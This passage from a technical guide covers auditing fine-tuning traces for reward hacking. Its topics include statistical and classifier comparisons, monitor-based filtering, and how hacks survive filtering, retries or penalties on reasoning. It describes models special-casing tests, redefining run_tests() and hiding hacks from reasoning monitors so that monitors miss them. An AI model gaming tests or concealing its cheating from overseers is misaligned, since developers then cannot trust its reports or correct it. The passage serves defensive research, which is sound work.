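Accepted and rejected traces can be compared on the same task only if the task has both. In the maths data from Deng and colleagues, only about 42% of the problems regularly had both. A hack that always works leaves its tasks with no rejected traces, so they also drop out of the comparison. For those tasks, the auditor has to compare the two prompts, which requires only one passing trace under each.

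### Counting simple features

The easiest method is to count features of each trace, such as length, stock phrases and edits to tests. Past failures suggest what to count. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured biases in five strong reward models. They found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist despite earlier work on them, and they also found biases towards the styles of particular models. Some features take very little code to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and counts blank lines to measure a bias towards many paragraphs.

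For agents, it helps to count actions along with their results. Mehtiyev and Assunção used fixed rules to sort each step into 13 types. These types distinguish a clean edit from one that causes a syntax error, and a passing test run from a failing one. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) uses similar rules to locate where failed and successful runs diverge, but does not explain why a run failed.

To test a difference, let p_A and p_R be the shares of accepted and rejected traces with the feature, n_A and n_R the sizes of the two sets, and p the share in both sets together. Then

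z = (p_A − p_R) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_R)).

For a phrase that appears in 18% of 6,500 accepted traces and 6% of 3,500 rejected ones, the pooled rate p is 13.8% and z is about 16.6, well above the 1.96 threshold for the usual 5% test. If the traces are independent, chance can't explain the gap, but the mix of tasks might explain all of it, as the last example showed.

Several traces of the same task are rarely independent. If each task has m traces, and the feature has correlation ρ between traces of the same task, the variance of the difference can grow by a factor of up to

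1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose the 10,000 traces are 16 attempts at each of 625 tasks. With ρ = 0.3 the factor is 5.5, and dividing 16.6 by its square root gives a z of 7.1. If the 16 attempts at each task either all have the phrase or all lack it, ρ is 1 and z falls to 4.1. Both z values are worst cases, because some of the error cancels when a task has traces in both sets.

A bootstrap avoids estimating ρ. The auditor draws 625 tasks at random with replacement, keeps all the traces of each drawn task together, and recalculates the difference, repeating this many times to see how much the difference varies. Jiang, Li and colleagues used 2,000 such resamples for the confidence intervals in HackTrace.

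Testing many features produces false leads. Among 1,000 features that don't differ, about 50 will pass a 5% test by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the required z to about 4.1 for 1,000 features and 4.9 for 60,000. The auditor can also use half of the tasks to choose promising features and test only those features on the other half, so the correction covers just a handful of tests.

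### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

Counting works only for features that someone has listed, but a classifier can search for a combination of features that separates the two sets. The auditor trains it on traces from some of the tasks, labelled "accepted" or "rejected", and tests it on traces from the other tasks. If its AUC on those other tasks is near 0.5, it has found no difference. If the AUC is well above 0.5, the auditor looks at which words or features carry the most weight and reads the traces with the most extreme scores.

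HackTrace tests this kind of comparison on traces where the answers are known, although its classifiers were trained on labels for hacking rather than acceptance. A simple word-frequency classifier ranked hacked traces above clean ones for the same problem with an AUC of 0.953. CodeBERT, a small language model for code, reached 0.969 after fine-tuning.

A classifier can also learn to recognise tasks. When Jiang, Li and colleagues trained CodeBERT to detect successful exploits of editable tests, its AUC was 0.929 across all traces but only 0.737 between traces of the same problem. Three problems supplied 80% of those exploits, so recognising the problem was often enough to identify an exploit. The within-task AUC is therefore the one to use here too, even when the test tasks are new.

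A classifier can be accurate without detecting the hack itself. In another experiment, Jiang, Li and colleagues used the word-frequency classifier as a penalty in reinforcement learning. The model kept cheating but largely stopped writing comments about it, and the classifier's AUC on passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14. If the words with the most weight come from comments, the auditor should check what the code beneath those comments does, then look for the same code without them.

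### Comparing single actions

In a long agent trace, a hack may take up only one or two steps. Hodoscope, the tool that Zhong and colleagues built, therefore compares actions instead of whole traces:

1. A language model summarises each action and its apparent purpose in two short lines, leaving out names specific to the task.
2. An embedding model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar actions get similar numbers.
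3. The tool places the actions on a two-dimensional map and estimates how densely each group of traces fills each region.
4. It highlights regions where one group is much denser than the others, and suggests an order for reading the actions there.

Zhong and colleagues tested it on three sets of traces with known hacks. In ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by cheating, they compared GPT-5's actions on impossible tasks with its actions on ordinary ones. In the other two sets, they compared one model's actions with those of other models on the same benchmark. The table gives the average position of the first hacked action in the reading order.

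| Traces | Hodoscope | Same tool without comparing groups | Random order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commit0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 62 | 91 |
| iQuest on SWE-bench | 3 | 4 | 29 |

Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two sets, the hacked actions formed such a dense cluster that reading the densest regions first worked nearly as well.

The Commit0 hack was unknown before this work. Agents had to rewrite code that the benchmark had removed, but the original was still in the project's history. After the maintainers deleted the history, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

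None of these tests compared accepted with rejected traces. The ImpossibleBench test comes closest to comparing an optimised prompt with a starting one, since it keeps the model the same and changes only the conditions.

### Asking a model what differs

An auditor can show a language model some accepted and rejected traces together and ask what distinguishes the two groups. Seeing traces together also helped the monitors that Deshpande and colleagues tested. But a model asked for differences will nearly always suggest some, so the auditor has to test its suggestions on traces the model wasn't shown.

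*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes a process for finding which features a reward model favours. One model reads several responses to the same question, along with their scores, and suggests features that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Other models then rewrite responses to add or remove each feature, changing as little else as possible. A feature counts as a bias if adding it raises the reward model's score but an independent judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version without it. The most promising features go through further rounds of variation, and those that remain are tested on held-out questions with a Bonferroni correction.

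The process found some biases that few people would have thought to list. On political questions, the reward model gave higher scores to responses with extra spaces between words. A typo in one response first prompted the incorrect hypothesis that the model rewarded spelling errors, and a later variation of that hypothesis was correct.

The held-out test and a manual check left 17 candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics. Only 10 were significant in a final, stricter test on new questions. An auditor who stopped after one held-out test might therefore pursue several false leads.

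To measure what the process misses, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy planted known biases, such as a preference for bulleted lists. The model could suggest the right feature even when the bias was weak compared with the noise. It did best when a moderate share of responses had the feature, and worse when very few or nearly all did. The researchers ran only ten trials per setting, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the rate for any one setting.

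### Features from inside a model

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, of which only a few are active at once. Many features match something a person can name, such as mentions of dogs. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) uses these features to compare datasets. Llama 3.3 70B reads each text, and the autoencoder records which of about 61,500 labelled features were active anywhere in it. For each feature, the auditor then calculates the share of texts in each dataset where it was active and subtracts one share from the other. The model that reads the texts needn't be the one that wrote them, so this also works for traces from a closed model.

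One test of the method used film descriptions from different genres, and another used answers that a model had written in different tones. GPT-5 compared the top five features with the true difference, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related feature and 0 otherwise. The averages were 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. Half exact matches and half related features would give 0.75. Some features were only indirectly related to the true difference. For an "organised" tone, for example, one top feature was about transitions between questions and answers in educational text.

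Another of their experiments is close to comparing two prompts on the same tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 2,000 coding problems with and without a line saying that it was being evaluated. With the line, the share of responses with structured thinking was 19 percentage points higher, and the share with formal definitions was 18 points higher.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues also had language models propose differences directly. The autoencoder method found larger differences on average and cost between an eighth and half as much. This advantage may not hold for every task, since Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy had less success using autoencoder features to find reward-model biases. The texts in Jiang and Sun's comparison were also shorter than 2,048 tokens, while agent traces can be many times longer.

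The features an autoencoder learns depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features, only 30% of the features also appeared when the starting weights were different. A hack may therefore have no feature of its own in the auditor's autoencoder, so finding no difference between accepted and rejected traces is weak evidence that there is none. When a feature does differ, the auditor should read the traces where it is active and then count instances of the behaviour directly.

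In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) build the same-task comparison into the autoencoder. They take pairs of responses to the same question, subtract one response's embedding from the other's, and train a small autoencoder on the differences. It has 32 features, about four of which are active for each pair. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes the chance that people prefer a response, with the difference in length held constant. An auditor could replace the preferred and dispreferred responses with accepted and rejected traces.

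On average, the 32 features predicted people's choices with an AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. In one dataset, some people had explained their choices in writing, and 60% of these explanations matched at least one active feature. Randomly chosen inactive features matched 33%, so perhaps half of the matches were due to chance.

Movva and colleagues left out maths and coding questions because text embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct. For the code-writing program, the method might show that accepted functions have more comments or a different structure, but it probably wouldn't show that they return wrong results.

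An auditor can also compare activations directly, by subtracting the average activations of rejected traces from those of accepted ones. The result is a direction, and projecting each trace's activations onto it gives the trace a score. The linear classifiers in HackTrace worked in a similar way and reached an AUC of 0.974, again with labels for hacking. The direction has no readable label, so the auditor has to work out its meaning from the traces with the highest and lowest scores.

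*LatentDiff* (2026) uses autoencoder features to choose which items to inspect. It estimates how much more likely each item is in one dataset than in the other, and shows the items that best distinguish the two. It does this for images, so its results are only weak evidence about traces.

### A hack or a mark of good work

Many of the differences between accepted and rejected traces will reflect good work. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks. If accepted traces contain more reading before editing, the developer probably wants the model to learn that.

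To tell the two apart, the auditor can check whether the feature still predicts acceptance among traces that an independent metric scores alike. Suppose that 5,000 of the program's 10,000 functions pass the hidden tests, and all of those also pass the visible tests. Of the other 5,000, 1,500 pass the visible tests and 3,500 fail both. A phrase could appear in 18% of accepted traces and 6% of rejected ones for either of these reasons:

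| | Accepted, passes hidden tests | Accepted, fails hidden tests | Rejected, fails hidden tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phrase goes with a hack | 3% | 68% | 6% |
| Phrase goes with good work | 21.6% | 6% | 6% |

The deciding comparison is between the last two columns, because all the functions in them fail the hidden tests. In the top row, the phrase is far more common among the functions the metric accepted than among those it rejected. In the bottom row, the phrase makes no difference to whether the metric accepts a failing function.

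If the independent metric gives a range of scores, the auditor can use a regression like Movva and colleagues' to predict acceptance from the feature, the independent score and the task. A noisy score makes this less reliable, because two traces with the same score may still differ in quality, so a feature that marks good work may still predict acceptance slightly. The check also fails if the independent metric has the same flaw as the selection metric. For example, functions copied from a leaked file pass both metrics, so features associated with copying would look like marks of good work.

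Editing a trace gives stronger evidence because it changes only the feature being tested. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 prompts, each with two similar responses, only one of which contained the keyword "AI". A reward model scored the response with the keyword higher 76.9% of the time, while four outside reward models more often scored the other response higher. *RewardExplainer* (2026) also uses edited responses to filter its candidates, and found six suspected biases from 50 pairs, including preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) instead edits the input to test whether a detail of the task changes a model's decision.

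Unit tests ignore comments, so deleting a phrase from a function's comments can't change its score. The auditor should instead delete the code that the phrase accompanies, such as a branch that handles the visible test inputs, and run the tests again. If the function then fails the visible tests, it needed that branch to pass, and the auditor only has to judge whether the branch is a legitimate part of the solution.

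An auditor can also add a confirmed hack to a monitor's instructions as an example, but this doesn't always help. Zhong and colleagues added six examples from Hodoscope to the instructions of four monitors. GPT-4o-mini's AUC rose from 0.619 to 0.684 and GPT-4.1's from 0.679 to 0.712, while GPT-5.4-nano's barely changed. The strongest monitor, GPT-5.4-mini, got worse, and its catch rate at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 86% to 58%. The auditor should therefore test the new instructions on labelled traces before adopting them.

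### Hacks that leave no difference

A hack that is equally common in both sets won't show up in any of these comparisons. If the program looks for an answer file in every run, for example, passing and failing runs will both contain that step. Comparing the optimised prompt with the starting one will reveal the behaviour if the optimiser added it. If the model behaved this way from the beginning, the auditor needs traces from another source, such as a different model running the same tasks.

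Failed hacks also hide the signal because they end up among the rejected traces, as most attempts to tamper with tests did in HackTrace. Suppose the program special-cases the tests in 30% of its traces, and those traces pass as often as the others. Special-casing will then appear in 30% of both the accepted and the rejected traces. If special-casing passes less often than honest code, the metric will appear to discourage it. To avoid this, the auditor can compare all traces under the optimised prompt, accepted and rejected, with all traces under the starting prompt on the same tasks.

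Rare hacks may be impossible to tell from luck. Suppose a trick appears in 20 of the 6,500 accepted traces and none of the 3,500 rejected ones, each on a different task. If the trick had nothing to do with passing, the chance of all 20 being accepted would be 0.65^20, or about 1 in 5,500. That would be strong evidence in a single planned test, but it wouldn't be significant after correcting for 1,000 features. Grouping variants of the same trick before counting can help. Five wordings of a special case, each in 20 traces, might all fail the test separately but would easily pass it as one group of 100.

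## Acting on flagged traces, and what survives filtering

Developers can delete the traces that these checks flag, but some bad traces survive any filter. The survivors tend to be the ones that the check is worst at recognising. Even sound traces can teach a model to hack if they came from a prompt that encouraged hacking.

### What deletion leaves

In an earlier example, a hack in the code-writing program's prompt led to 6,500 accepted traces, 1,500 of them bad and 5,000 sound. A check with a 70% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 1,050 of the bad traces and 250 of the sound ones. If the developer deletes everything flagged, 5,200 traces remain and 450 of them are bad, which reduces the share of bad traces from 23% to 8.7%.

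In general, a filter with catch rate c and false-alarm rate f multiplies the ratio of bad to sound traces by

(1 − c) / (1 − f).

Here the factor is about 0.32, so the ratio falls from 0.30 to 0.095. To cut the batch's bad share to 1%, a check with the same false-alarm rate would have to catch 97% of the bad traces. Two checks that each catch 70% would cut the bad share to 2.9% if their errors were independent, but they rarely are.

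The harm that 450 bad functions would do is hard to estimate. Hacking can spread beyond the tasks in the training data. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, fine-tuning models to hack on tasks where hacking did minor harm raised their hacking rate on serious-harm tasks from 28% to 78%. But the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, and the training data was designed to teach hacking, so we can't infer from the result what 8.7% contamination would do.

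### Drop, repair or start again

Dropping a trace is easy and suits isolated mistakes. However, the filter is itself a selection metric, and the model will learn whatever it favours. Li and Shi (2026), in *Never Stop Thinking*, found this when they trained voice agents on runs that had passed a set of automatic checks. They applied the same preference for brevity to every task, and the agents got worse at tasks that need several tool calls in a row, where a good run is long. A monitor that tends to flag long or unusual functions could similarly remove too many of the hard tasks, so the auditor should compare the mix of tasks before and after deletion.

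Repairing a trace means editing it until it is sound, for example by deleting a branch that returns stored answers for the test inputs. The reasoning that led to that branch stays in the trace unless someone rewrites it too. A model can do the rewriting, but this kind of repair produced the maths solution that reached √5 through two mistakes. Running the task again under a corrected prompt is usually safer.

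Dropping the whole task makes sense when its tests are weak or the developer has made several attempts at it. Suppose a task has eight accepted traces and all of them are hacks. The check flags 5.6 of them on average, so deleting only the flagged traces leaves two or three hacks in the data. Dropping every task with at least three flagged traces would remove this task 99% of the time and a task with eight sound traces 0.6% of the time. These percentages assume that the check's errors are independent. A trick that gets past the check once will often get past it on every trace of that task, so the real advantage of dropping whole tasks is smaller.

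When many flags point to the same trick, the developer should fix the metric, search again and collect new traces. Suppose this lowers the chance that a bad function passes from 30% back to 5%, and half of the functions are still correct.

| Response | Bad traces | All remaining traces | Bad share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep everything | 1,500 | 6,500 | 23.1% |
| Drop flagged traces | 450 | 5,200 | 8.7% |
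| Fix the metric, search again, collect new traces | 250 | 5,250 | 4.8% |
| Fix the metric, then drop flagged traces | 75 | 4,825 | 1.6% |

Fixing the source of bad traces removes more of them than filtering does and loses no sound ones. It requires another search, unless the developer only needs to delete a line from the prompt, in which case a new collection run is enough.

### Screening and penalties

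The best evidence on acting on a monitor's flags comes from reinforcement learning, where a developer can either ignore a flagged attempt or punish it. *Steering RL Training* (2025) compares the two by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard programming problems. The model's instructions mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate its answers, but a flaw in the environment let the model replace that function by defining its own `run_tests()` in its answer.

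Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 steps of training with no countermeasure, it hacked in 79%. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but replaced the function anyway.

Screening left flagged answers out of the weight update. Penalties subtracted as much reward from a flagged answer as a correct answer received. The exact monitor had labels showing which answers passed only the model's own tests, the probe read activations, and the judge was Claude Haiku 4.5. Each combination of a monitor with screening or penalties had three training runs.

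| Monitor | Hacking with penalties | Hacking with screening | Coding skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | About 0% | 0.9% | Better than after training without the flaw |
| Probe | 0% | One run in three learned to hack | Better than with the judge |
| Model judge | Mostly prevented | Two runs in three learned to hack | Clearly worse than with the exact monitor or the probe |

The judge caught 85% to 95% of the hacks but flagged so many honest answers that it was right only about half the time.

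The researchers also flipped some of the exact monitor's labels so that it was right only 90% or 70% of the time. Penalties still suppressed hacking better than screening did, but they damaged coding skill more, probably because a penalty applies to the whole answer and discourages its legitimate parts too. Across all monitors of equal accuracy, screening left the model 2.3 percentage points better at coding than penalties did.

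One penalty run failed with a 90% accurate monitor because hacks still earned more points on average than ordinary wrong answers. An ordinary wrong answer earned 0.5 points for correct formatting. A hack earned 0.5 if the monitor caught it and 3.5 if it didn't, for an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points. A larger penalty would have reversed this, but it would also have taken more points from wrongly flagged answers.

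Hacking broke out in 4 of 15 screening runs and 1 of 15 penalty runs. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time, so the advantage of penalties is less certain than it looks.

The probe's success has not held up well either. In the follow-up paper, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, models penalised by a simple probe or judge consistently learned to hack in ways that evaded the monitor. Less accurate simulated monitors worked better because their errors were random, which gave the model no consistent weakness to exploit. Better designs still worked in two other environments in the same paper, a medical chat and a biography writer, where they cut hacking from between 70% and 100% to 0%. In HackTrace, Jiang and colleagues used their activation monitor as a penalty and reduced the share of passing solutions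 that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%, while the monitor stayed accurate.

Supervised fine-tuning on accepted traces can only leave traces out, so screening is the closer comparison. When the exact monitor was used for screening, it flagged only successful hacks, so correct answers that also replaced the test function stayed in training. Such attempts became more common, and some hacking occurred as well. An auditor should therefore delete traces with attempted hacks as well as successful ones, even if the answer is correct.

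Flagged traces could also serve as the rejected examples in preference training. That would work more like a penalty, and might similarly teach the model to avoid whatever the monitor detects.

### Retrying until the monitor is silent

Deleting flagged traces leaves gaps in the data. The easy way to fill them, rerunning each flagged task until a trace passes both the metric and the monitor, can undo the filtering.

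Suppose the program can pass 1,500 tasks only by hacking, and the monitor catches 70% of hacks. With one attempt per task, 450 hacks remain in the data. If the developer allows up to ten attempts per task, the chance that at least one hack gets past the monitor is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%, so about 1,460 of these tasks end up with a hacked trace. Alongside the 5,000 sound traces, hacked traces again make up 23% of the data. A single rerun raises their share from 8.7% to about 13%.

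The surviving hacks are also harder to find. Suppose four in five hacks have a comment that reveals the hack, and the monitor catches 85% of those but only 10% of the rest, for an overall catch rate of 70%. Of the original 1,500 hacks, 300 have no such comment. After one round of deletion, 270 of the 450 survivors have none. If the developer instead uses the monitor to choose which attempt to keep, then after ten attempts about 870 of the 1,460 surviving hacks have none, nearly triple the original 300.

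The same thing can happen unintentionally, for example in a pipeline that automatically retries whenever a trace fails a check. The developer should change the prompt before rerunning flagged tasks, and drop any that the monitor flags again.

### When a penalty reaches the reasoning

Reinforcement learning repeats this selection at every step. Attempts that happen to escape the monitor receive more reward, so training makes similar attempts more common in the next batch.

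*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which this happened by accident, when a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of hacks that the model's reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common.

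If those features track the number of hacks, hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning roughly quadrupled, while openly described ones fell by only about a tenth. Someone reading the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. The run was small and wasn't part of any released model. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty was the cause.

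A one-off filter differs because the traces already exist when the monitor reads them. Nothing can adapt to the monitor, so the number of silent hacks can't rise, but their share of the remaining hacks can rise sharply. A filter that let silent hacks through 4.5 times as often as open ones would change that share as much as Google's entire training run did. The filter in the last example lets them through six times as often.

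The difference disappears if the developer repeats the cycle. Suppose fine-tuning teaches the model to write commented and uncommented hacks in the proportions it saw, and the same monitor then filters the model's new traces. In that example, uncommented hacks would rise from 20% of all hacks to 60% after one round and 90% after two. Alternating between prompt optimisation and fine-tuning, as Soylu and colleagues did, would create such a cycle if each round used the same monitor.

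Developers set different limits on how monitor outputs and reasoning traces may influence training. Google's safety report, as quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, says the company avoids "using monitor outputs as a training signal or intervention". Read literally, this would rule out any use of a monitor to filter fine-tuning data. The approach in *Can you just train models not to scheme?* is looser. Its reinforcement learning rewards only actions, without looking at the reasoning, but the speaker acknowledges that the earlier supervised fine-tuning puts some pressure on the reasoning.

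The risk is probably small enough to accept for a single filtering pass. It would be smaller if the auditor used only the code and execution records to decide which traces to delete, and kept the reasoning monitor for testing the trained model. But traces with sound code and suspicious reasoning would then stay in the training set.

### Sound answers that teach hacking

Azarbal and colleagues (2025) tested whether such traces do any harm. They gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming tasks, each with a few test cases in the prompt. One test case was wrong, so the model could pass them all only by special-casing. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. Under this prompt, 28% of its answers were hacks.

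The researchers then built a training set of 146 examples without any hacks. They sampled ten answers per task, used a model judge to select an honest one, and removed any remaining hacks. They also checked the answers by hand and found two or three special-cased functions that the judge had missed.

Two copies of GPT-4o-mini were fine-tuned on these examples. The copy trained with the system prompt used to generate the answers hacked less afterwards. The copy trained on the same answers without that prompt hacked significantly more than before on new tasks of the same kind. Training on outputs after removing or replacing the prompt that produced them is called recontextualised training.

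Overlooked hacks can't easily explain this, because both copies trained on the same answers. The reasoning is a more likely cause. In half of the traces the model mentioned the test cases, in 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it noted that one was wrong. In some, it considered working around the wrong test and then wrote the correct function anyway. That reasoning responds to an instruction in the system prompt, so a model trained on it without the prompt learns to think about beating the tests when nobody has asked it to.

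Recontextualised training on honest answers produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks. This comparison makes the result look worse than it is, because the ordinary training kept the system prompt, which could have taught the model to hack only when told to. Recontextualised training on hacks is the fairer comparison, and it raised hacking the most.

To see whether the effect depended on the model, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's traces. Recontextualised training raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. A plausible explanation is that the reasoning makes a model consider hacking, while the honest answers teach it to decide against it. A model that already considers hacking learns little from the reasoning, so the honest answers have the larger effect. Even so, every model hacked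 more after recontextualised training than after ordinary training on the same answers.

The study is small, covering one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models hack today. They didn't train a model on the answers alone, without the reasoning, but agreed with readers that this test would be valuable. If hacking still rose, the model would have to be learning it from the functions themselves. Otherwise, deleting the reasoning would be a simple fix wherever the developer doesn't need it.

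Related work makes the result more believable but does not settle it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which training on documents that discussed a model's tendency to hack, but contained no demonstrations, could raise or lower its hacking.

Developers can also use the effect of context in the other direction, through inoculation prompting. They ask for the hack during training and remove the request afterwards, so that the model associates hacking with the request. *Steering RL Training* found that this gave modest and very uneven protection under reinforcement learning, and that the most protective prompt reduced coding skill the most. The paper cites earlier work in which inoculation prompting reduced hacking under supervised fine-tuning, also with large differences between prompts.

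The code-writing program resembles the setup Azarbal and colleagues studied. If GEPA has written an instruction to special-case the tests, even the 5,000 sound traces were generated under an instruction to cheat. Many developers fine-tune so that they can stop using a long prompt, and would naturally remove it from the training inputs. Filtering on the reasoning would remove the openly suspicious traces and keep the less obvious ones, as in the last section. Deleting the instruction and collecting new traces avoids both problems. If that is too expensive, the developer can keep the full prompt in the training inputs, since ordinary training on honest answers lowered hacking, but should then test the model without it.

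### Traits in unrelated data

Data can also carry a trait that no reader could find in it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. They told a model in its system prompt that it loved owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any that broke the required format. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on the numbers without the system prompt, named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Other traits spread the same way, including broadly harmful behaviour from a model fine-tuned to produce it. Code and reasoning could carry traits too.

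The effect largely disappeared when the two models started from different weights. The usual explanation is that a trait slightly shifts many of a model's output probabilities, and only a model with nearly the same weights acquires the trait from those shifts.

BootstrapFinetune meets that condition by default, because the program's own model generates the traces and then trains on them. The owl experiment also resembles this setting because the trait came from a prompt. But a favourite animal is a much simpler trait than a habit of special-casing tests, and the prompt was not optimised. The experiment is a reason to distrust traces from a bad prompt, even after filtering, but it doesn't show that they will pass on the hack.

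Using a different model family to generate the traces should block most subliminal learning, but not the effect of readable reasoning. In Azarbal and colleagues' transfer tests, the traces also changed models other than the one that wrote them, which suggests that readable reasoning caused much of the effect. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the traces, so subliminal learning may have added to it.

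### Testing the trained model

A filtered set can still teach hacking, so the developer has to test the fine-tuned model. The simplest way is to score the program before and after fine-tuning on the same fresh tasks, using both the visible and the hidden tests. As with the optimised prompt, the warning sign is a score that rises more on the visible tests than on the hidden ones.

Tasks with a deliberately wrong visible test are a more sensitive check. A correct function fails the wrong test, so any function that passes it is almost certainly special-cased, and no judge is needed to detect this. The developer should run these tasks with the prompt that users will have, with no prompt, and with a prompt that invites cheating. A model that hacks only when invited is less worrying than one that hacks uninvited, but the developer should record both results before release.

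Small increases in the hacking rate take many tasks to detect. The developer needs about 585 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 5%. Fine-tuning a comparison model on the same number of traces from the starting prompt can help identify the cause of an increase. If both models hack more than they did before fine-tuning, the cause is probably something other than the optimised prompt, such as the tasks or the metric.

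The tests should cover exploits that were not in the training data, because some models that learn to hack go on to use new exploits unprompted, as GPT-OSS did in EleutherAI's experiments.

They should also look at behaviour other than hacking. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to hack in its production coding environments also became more broadly misaligned, for example by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious users. An open reproduction, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found serious misalignment on some tests, but not consistently. Both studies used reinforcement learning with far more hacking than a filtered data set would contain, so a broad misalignment test is a precaution.

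The reproduction also gives a reason not to rely on the trained model's reasoning. When training penalised the model for drifting from its starting point, it learned to hack while its reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed the hacking.

Public benchmarks can provide an outside reference. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a 25-scenario benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. GPT-6.2 Astra hacked at a rate of 0.8%, the lowest of any model tested, and Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%. Gray Swan recommends aiming for a rate very close to zero. If each opportunity is independent, an agent that hacks 0.8% of the time has a 55% chance of doing so at least once in 100 opportunities. A general benchmark may not include the trick the optimiser found, so the tasks with wrong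 tests are still needed.

The developer should test the exact weights that will be released. In *Steering RL Training*, runs that differed only in their random seed often ended either with almost no hacking or with hacking in 40% to 60% of answers. Supervised fine-tuning may vary less between runs, but a clean result from one run is still weak evidence that the next will be clean.

If the model fails, the developer can return to the earlier weights and fix the prompt, the metric or the data. Retraining with new seeds until a model passes would be the same mistake as rerunning a task until the monitor flags nothing. As with the locked set of hidden tests, the final check before release needs tasks that did not influence earlier decisions.
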